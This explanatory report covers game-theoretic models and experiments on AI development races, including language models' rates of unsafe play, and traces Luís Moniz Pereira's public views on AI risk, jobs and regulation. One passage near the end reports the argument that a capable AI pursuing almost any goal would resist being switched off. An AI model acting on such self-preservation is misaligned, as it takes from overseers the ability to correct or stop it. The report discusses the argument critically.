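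At a speed advantage of 1.5, the three risk levels fall in the three zones of the 2020 model. That model predicts a switch from unsafe to safe work between 60% and 90% risk, as does the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports the evolutionary model's predictions at its main settings, shown here beside what people did from the second round on.

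| Maximum setback risk | Zone in the 2020 model | Predicted unsafe play | Actual unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Dilemma | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Compliance | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The higher rate at 10% is weaker evidence of a response to risk than it looks. The researchers added the 10% group after the first participants had departed from the original model's predictions. About 69% of that group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference in rates is not statistically significant.

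These results count against the 2020 model as a description of how people behave, but they don't test it directly, because the payoffs differ. In the model, two unsafe developers reach the prize sooner and so earn more per round, whereas in the experiment the race lasts just as long whatever they do. Mutual safety therefore pays more once the maximum risk exceeds 13%, instead of the model's 33%. Calculated from the experiment's payoffs, the risk above which imitation favours Always Safe over Always Unsafe is about 66%. That is still between 60% and 90%, so the difference in payoffs alone does not explain why people failed to switch.

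The experiment also allowed players to start with an unsafe move and then copy the rival, a strategy that the 2020 model left out. Against an Always Safe player, this strategy finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round creates a setback risk of only 10%, so the player would average about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. A high maximum risk therefore does little to deter a small amount of well-timed unsafe work.

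The loser's immunity from setbacks also matters. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so never faces a setback. In a nine-round race, the Conditionally Safe player would keep about 17 points, while two Always Unsafe players with a maximum risk of 90% would average about 7 each, so losing on purpose can be better at that risk.

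Finally, participants could not copy more successful players, the process that evolutionary models describe. Fernández Domingos and Han brought their model closer to the data by making imitation much less sensitive to payoffs and adding more random switching. But random choice among their four strategies would produce about 50% unsafe play at every risk level, so the better fit only weakly supports the theory.

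### Rivals and falling behind

The experiment's main positive findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to choose UNSAFE after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). When the player had just been safe and the gap between the players was average, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe.

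The registered regression gives a weaker result, 0.282 (p = 0.057). It lets the general level of unsafe play vary between pairs, so part of the apparent response to rivals may reflect that some pairs were less cautious than others.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from it. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead was associated with a lower chance of an unsafe choice, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead reverses. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations isolates the effect of one move on the next, since every move depends on the whole history of the race. The idea that competitors provoke each other into taking risks is plausible and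 fits the data, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of UNSAFE choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. The human rate was 56%.

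Players with similar averages can behave very differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the risk level. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but no single factor predicted its choices well. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was also safe at the middle risk level of 60%, which would mean it chose what earns the pair more at all three levels. That may be easier when both players are copies of the same model.

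Instructions to the models affected unsafe play far more than anything measured in people did. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured risk preference barely correlated with unsafe play. For AI agents making such choices, the wording of the prompt may therefore matter more than the incentives.

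The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race correctly in only 37% of tests and updated the state correctly after a move in 22%. A model can therefore recite the rules and still lose track of the game. The seven models did not take this test, so it doesn't show whether they lost track too.

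Races with three to five players used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither showed the steady decline in safety that the 2020 model predicts as short races gain players, although adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts.

### Firms that look ahead

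Companies can choose what to do by considering how a rival will respond, as well as by copying whoever did well last time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that anticipate each other's responses. It starts from a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

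Each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

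Slowing down together costs each firm profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing down alone costs (1 − g)α, because the rival keeps advancing. The outcome depends on how the danger from racing, expressed as a rate of disaster, compares with these two costs. If the danger is below the lower cost, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above the higher cost, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by departing from it, and constant racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two costs are 0.5 and 1.

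In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each paces until either one races, after which both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. This range resembles the dilemma zone, since both firms would be better off with restraint. But in the 2020 model imitation drives the population towards unsafe work, whereas here the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

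Foresight is one reason for the difference, but the models also differ in other ways. In the 2020 model, the first developer to finish wins a prize that later retaliation cannot affect. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits indefinitely, so future racing can still hurt them, and a disaster would harm them all. Gan's laboratories are also forward-looking and would all suffer in a catastrophe, but they compete for a prize and race. Each fixes its research effort at the start, so it cannot punish a rival later.

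The threat is also weaker if a firm can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that abandons pacing can use the delay to build a lead that it keeps even after the rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. They can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

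## Public statements on risk, work and regulation, 2005 to 2025

Pereira has discussed AI in Portuguese newspapers and magazines for two decades. In early interviews he was confident about intelligent machines and relaxed about losing control of them. By 2018 he was predicting a society of castes, and in 2023 he supported a pause in AI development. For most of that time he held that the people who own and use machines are more dangerous than the machines.

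### Early confidence

When Curto (2005) asked Pereira about machines rebelling, he replied that there was no terrorist movement run by computers, and that they had no political party or trade union either. His reply gave the piece its title, *Não há um movimento terrorista gerido por computadores*. He said that people who feared a robot would harm them could build another robot to restrain it. He also said that emotions are not exclusive to humans. He expected computers to replace people in some tasks, but blamed society, not computers, for failing to deal with lost jobs.

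In 2009 he predicted that moral reasoning by computers would be commonplace within 30 to 40 years. He said morality was a product of evolution, so scientists could study it in a laboratory like any other natural phenomenon. When asked about losing control of machines, he replied that people had never controlled everything, and gave the financial crisis as an example. He gave a philosophical basis for this outlook in Expresso's *As máquinas estão cada vez mais humanas* (2016), where he argued that everything is computation, so a mind does not need a biological body. Even if that is right, it shows only that machines could have minds, not when they will have them or how they will behave.

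When Morais (2015) asked whether Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had reason to be alarmed about AI, Pereira said that knowledge is never dangerous in itself. He thought the only cause for alarm was that opportunists might use AI to dominate other people. He also suspected that some critics of AI wanted its research money for their own fields, and remarked that Hawking had just obtained generous funding to search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

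He was more worried about weapons. He told Morais that it was utopian to expect a human always to control a weapon's decisions, because nobody can control a swarm of attacking drones any more than a colony of ants. In both cases, the group's behaviour emerges from its members. He proposed giving the machines ethical software. But the ant comparison also weakens the case for that remedy, since good rules for each drone do not guarantee good behaviour by the swarm.

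### Weapons and cheaper workers, 2018

By 2018 he thought the remedy was decades away. In *A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task*, his own translation of an interview with the magazine *Visão*, Pereira (2018) said that no technique could yet certify the moral properties of a machine. He was one of 56 academics who had called for a boycott of a South Korean university over a project to develop autonomous war robots. He said that an atomic bomb needs very complicated technology, but anyone can get a drone, and one carrying explosives could fly through a window without anybody knowing who had sent it. NOVA LINCS's *Artificial Intelligence without ethics?* (2018) reported his warning about malicious use of AI and his call for Europe to include ethics in its plans to compete in the field.

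Pereira proposed a basic set of general moral rules, which programmers would adapt to each culture and robots would revise as situations unfolded. These rules would still leave legal responsibility unsettled. He asked whether the car, the state, the manufacturer or the owner would be to blame if two driverless cars collided.

In the interview, Pereira also discussed the project that became the race models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had chosen it as one of ten projects to fund from about 200 applications. Pereira described companies neglecting safety as they rushed to be first to market. A company that did so might lose access to information its competitors shared, or to a common fund that all of them had paid into at the start.

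Pereira called it inevitable that machines would take jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor. He predicted that the owners of robots and software would form the highest caste, followed by the administrators of the machines, then their executives, and finally the people they exploited. Riots would follow, and the owners would use the robots to put them down. He expected professions to become like Uber, with an architect, for example, getting a call offering three hours' work checking a floor plan against the regulations. Hundreds of thousands of people were already earning money by teaching machines, which he said would put them out of work. He was certain that all this would happen in the 21st century.

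He did not think technology alone dictated this outcome. A company builds on contributions from society, beginning with the universities, so he asked why its president should benefit most. He wanted much more redistribution but saw the gap widening. He still held, as he had in 2005, that society is responsible for how it responds, but he was now less confident that it would respond well.

### The pause letter and a second statement, 2023

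In a June 2023 interview, Pereira said that he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He compared releasing untested AI to selling an uncertified aircraft or drug. He called AI a "cognitive virus" and conceded that nobody can stop it. He also complained that universities depend on money from industry, which makes it harder for academics to criticise companies. Funding can influence research on either side of the debate, and his own work on AI races had a grant from the organisation that published the letter.

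He described the letter, not quite accurately, as a request to delay "ChatGPT5". The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop *training* systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they were not trying to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

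The difference matters because a company can train a model and use it internally long before selling it, and a delay in release would not prevent that. Pereira's comparison with aircraft supports control over release more than control over training, since manufacturers build and test a prototype before regulators certify it. But the comparison fits another of the letter's demands, for independently audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

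Certification also requires a test. Aviation and drug regulators have such tests, but Pereira said in 2018 that none existed for the moral behaviour of machines. If that was still true, requiring certification would effectively ban products until someone invented a test, unless regulators accepted something weaker. The requirement would also be less targeted than the 2020 race model supports, since he and his co-authors advised regulators to find out how long and how risky a race is before regulating it.

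His concession that nobody can stop AI is compatible with signing the call for a six-month pause, since a pause only delays development. Rules on drugs did not stop the development of drugs either. The organisers thought that if every laboratory publicly committed to the pause, each would feel less pressure to keep going, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

The Future of Life Institute's sample of prominent signatories includes The Anh Han and Luís Caires, then head of Pereira's research laboratory in Lisbon. The sample covers only a small fraction of the more than 27,000 signatures and does not include Pereira, so the evidence that he signed is his own account.

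He said in the same interview that he had signed a second statement. This was very probably the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center published it on 30 May, three weeks before the interview, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A copy of the page from the next day lists "Luís Moniz Pereira" as a professor emeritus in Lisbon. The list also includes Han and Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming. The organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

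### A new social contract, 2025

Pereira wrote again about work and wealth in an April 2025 article, *Um novo contrato social* ("A new social contract"). He wanted companies to share the profits from AI with workers, and he distrusted the motives behind proposals for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He argued that rules on AI must apply everywhere because companies can move. He also wrote that machines "can and should be our slaves". The article is his latest detailed statement on these subjects. In November 2025 he was a guest on a television programme about critical thinking in the age of AI, but INESC-ID's *Joana Campos and Helena Moniz discuss critical thinking* (2025) describes only the other two guests' contributions. His known views therefore predate the main AI results of 2026.

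Profit-sharing would address his 2018 complaint about who benefits, but it may not replace lost wages. If a firm replaces a worker who costs €30,000 a year with a system that costs €10,000, and its output stays the same, it gains €20,000 a year. Even if it gave the worker the whole gain, they would be €10,000 a year short until they found other work. If competitors buy the same system and cut their prices, much of the gain goes to customers, leaving little profit to share.

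A scheme based on employment would also miss people no firm ever hired. A basic income would reach them. Its promoters' motives might be a reason to check how large the payment would be and who would pay for it, but they do not show that the policy would fail.

The remark about slaves is hard to reconcile with his earlier philosophy. He argued for years that minds do not depend on biology and that machines could one day have feelings. If so, keeping machines with feelings as slaves might wrong them. He could answer that existing machines have no feelings, which would justify using them as tools now but would not support a general rule that machines should be slaves.

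### Extinction and the machine revolt

In the same 2025 article, Pereira dismissed the idea of a machine revolt as entertainment that distracts from real problems. Less than two years earlier, he had apparently signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside that of nuclear war.

These positions are compatible up to a point. The one-sentence statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction. Someone who thinks the danger comes from human misuse could sign it with weapons in mind. People could also lose control without any machine wanting to rebel, as in Pereira's example of the drone swarm. On that reading, he is rejecting the film plot in which machines resent their makers and seize power.

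The pause letter is harder to fit with this view. Its signatories asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and treated loss of control as a reason to act in 2023. The organisers denied that concern about future systems competes with concern about present harms. Pereira might have signed because he wanted regulation, without accepting every reason in the letter. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely.

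But a machine does not need resentment to resist control. Many AI safety researchers worry that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Calling a revolt entertainment does not answer that argument, and neither does calling machines slaves, which assumes that they will obey. Pereira's 2025 view is closer to what he said in 2005 than to the text he signed in 2023.

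### Three levels of cognition

Part of Pereira's case against the excitement about AI is that current systems lack most of what he means by intelligence. He distinguishes three levels of cognition:

1. Predicting from patterns: dark clouds usually come before rain, so it will probably rain.
2. Hypothetical reasoning: if I close the window, the floor will stay dry.
3. Counterfactual reasoning: the floor got wet, but it would have stayed dry had I closed the window.

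(The weather examples are not Pereira's.) The scheme closely resembles the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, whose procedure for counterfactuals Pereira adapted in his logic programs. Pereira places current AI on the first level only. He had similarly told *Visão* in 2018 that most of what people called AI was really data science, and that Google's translator understood nothing of the sentences it translated. Pereira listed imagining, arguing and proving mathematical theorems among the abilities still largely missing from everyday applications.

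AI systems can now prove important theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle consisting of a list of conditions, each with up to three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's system found a method whose running time grows more slowly than that.

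This is strong evidence against placing current AI only on the first level. Proving that a method works on every such puzzle requires supposing an arbitrary puzzle and deriving what follows, which is hypothetical reasoning. The system could not have copied the result, since nobody had published one. The refutation also came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, so it was more than text that resembled a proof.

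How a system learns doesn't settle what it can work out afterwards, so it wouldn't be enough for Pereira to reply that developers train these systems to predict text. If "predicting from patterns" includes discovering and proving new theorems, the first level is no longer a meaningful limit.

The theorem is weaker evidence about the third level, because it does not concern what would have happened in a particular case. A better test could use Pereira's own logic programs. A researcher could invent an unfamiliar chain of causes, describe it in plain English, and ask a language model whether the outcome would have occurred without one of the events. The researcher could then change one fact, as in the trolley case where the side track loops back, and check whether the model's answer changes when the logic program's does. Results would probably vary between models, since the small Qwen model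 in the 2026 race experiments did poorly even on simple hypothetical steps.

### Jobs so far

The evidence for Pereira's forecast of mass unemployment is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This would be consistent with companies keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

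Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused at least part of the decline.

Neither result refutes a forecast for the whole century, and AI systems have improved so quickly that employment figures may not yet reflect what they can do. But the figures don't support the word "inevitable". They also test only part of his forecast, because the architect in his example still has work, three hours at a time, and his exploited caste lives at the edge of survival but is not necessarily unemployed. Wages, job security and the share of income that goes to owners would be better tests.

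### Rules that hold everywhere

Pereira's argument that companies can move applies most strongly to rules that make development slower or more expensive. In the race models, a safe developer with an unsafe rival usually loses the prize, so a country that regulates alone might let another take the lead. The argument is weaker for rules on sales, because a government can require every product sold in its market to meet a standard, wherever the developer is based, as governments already do with aircraft and drugs.

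The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, and Pereira objected to the delay in applying it. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and cover some forms of social scoring, whose use in China he had criticised in 2018. Obligations for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

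The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it leaves out the weapons that worried him most. Governments discussed those weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.
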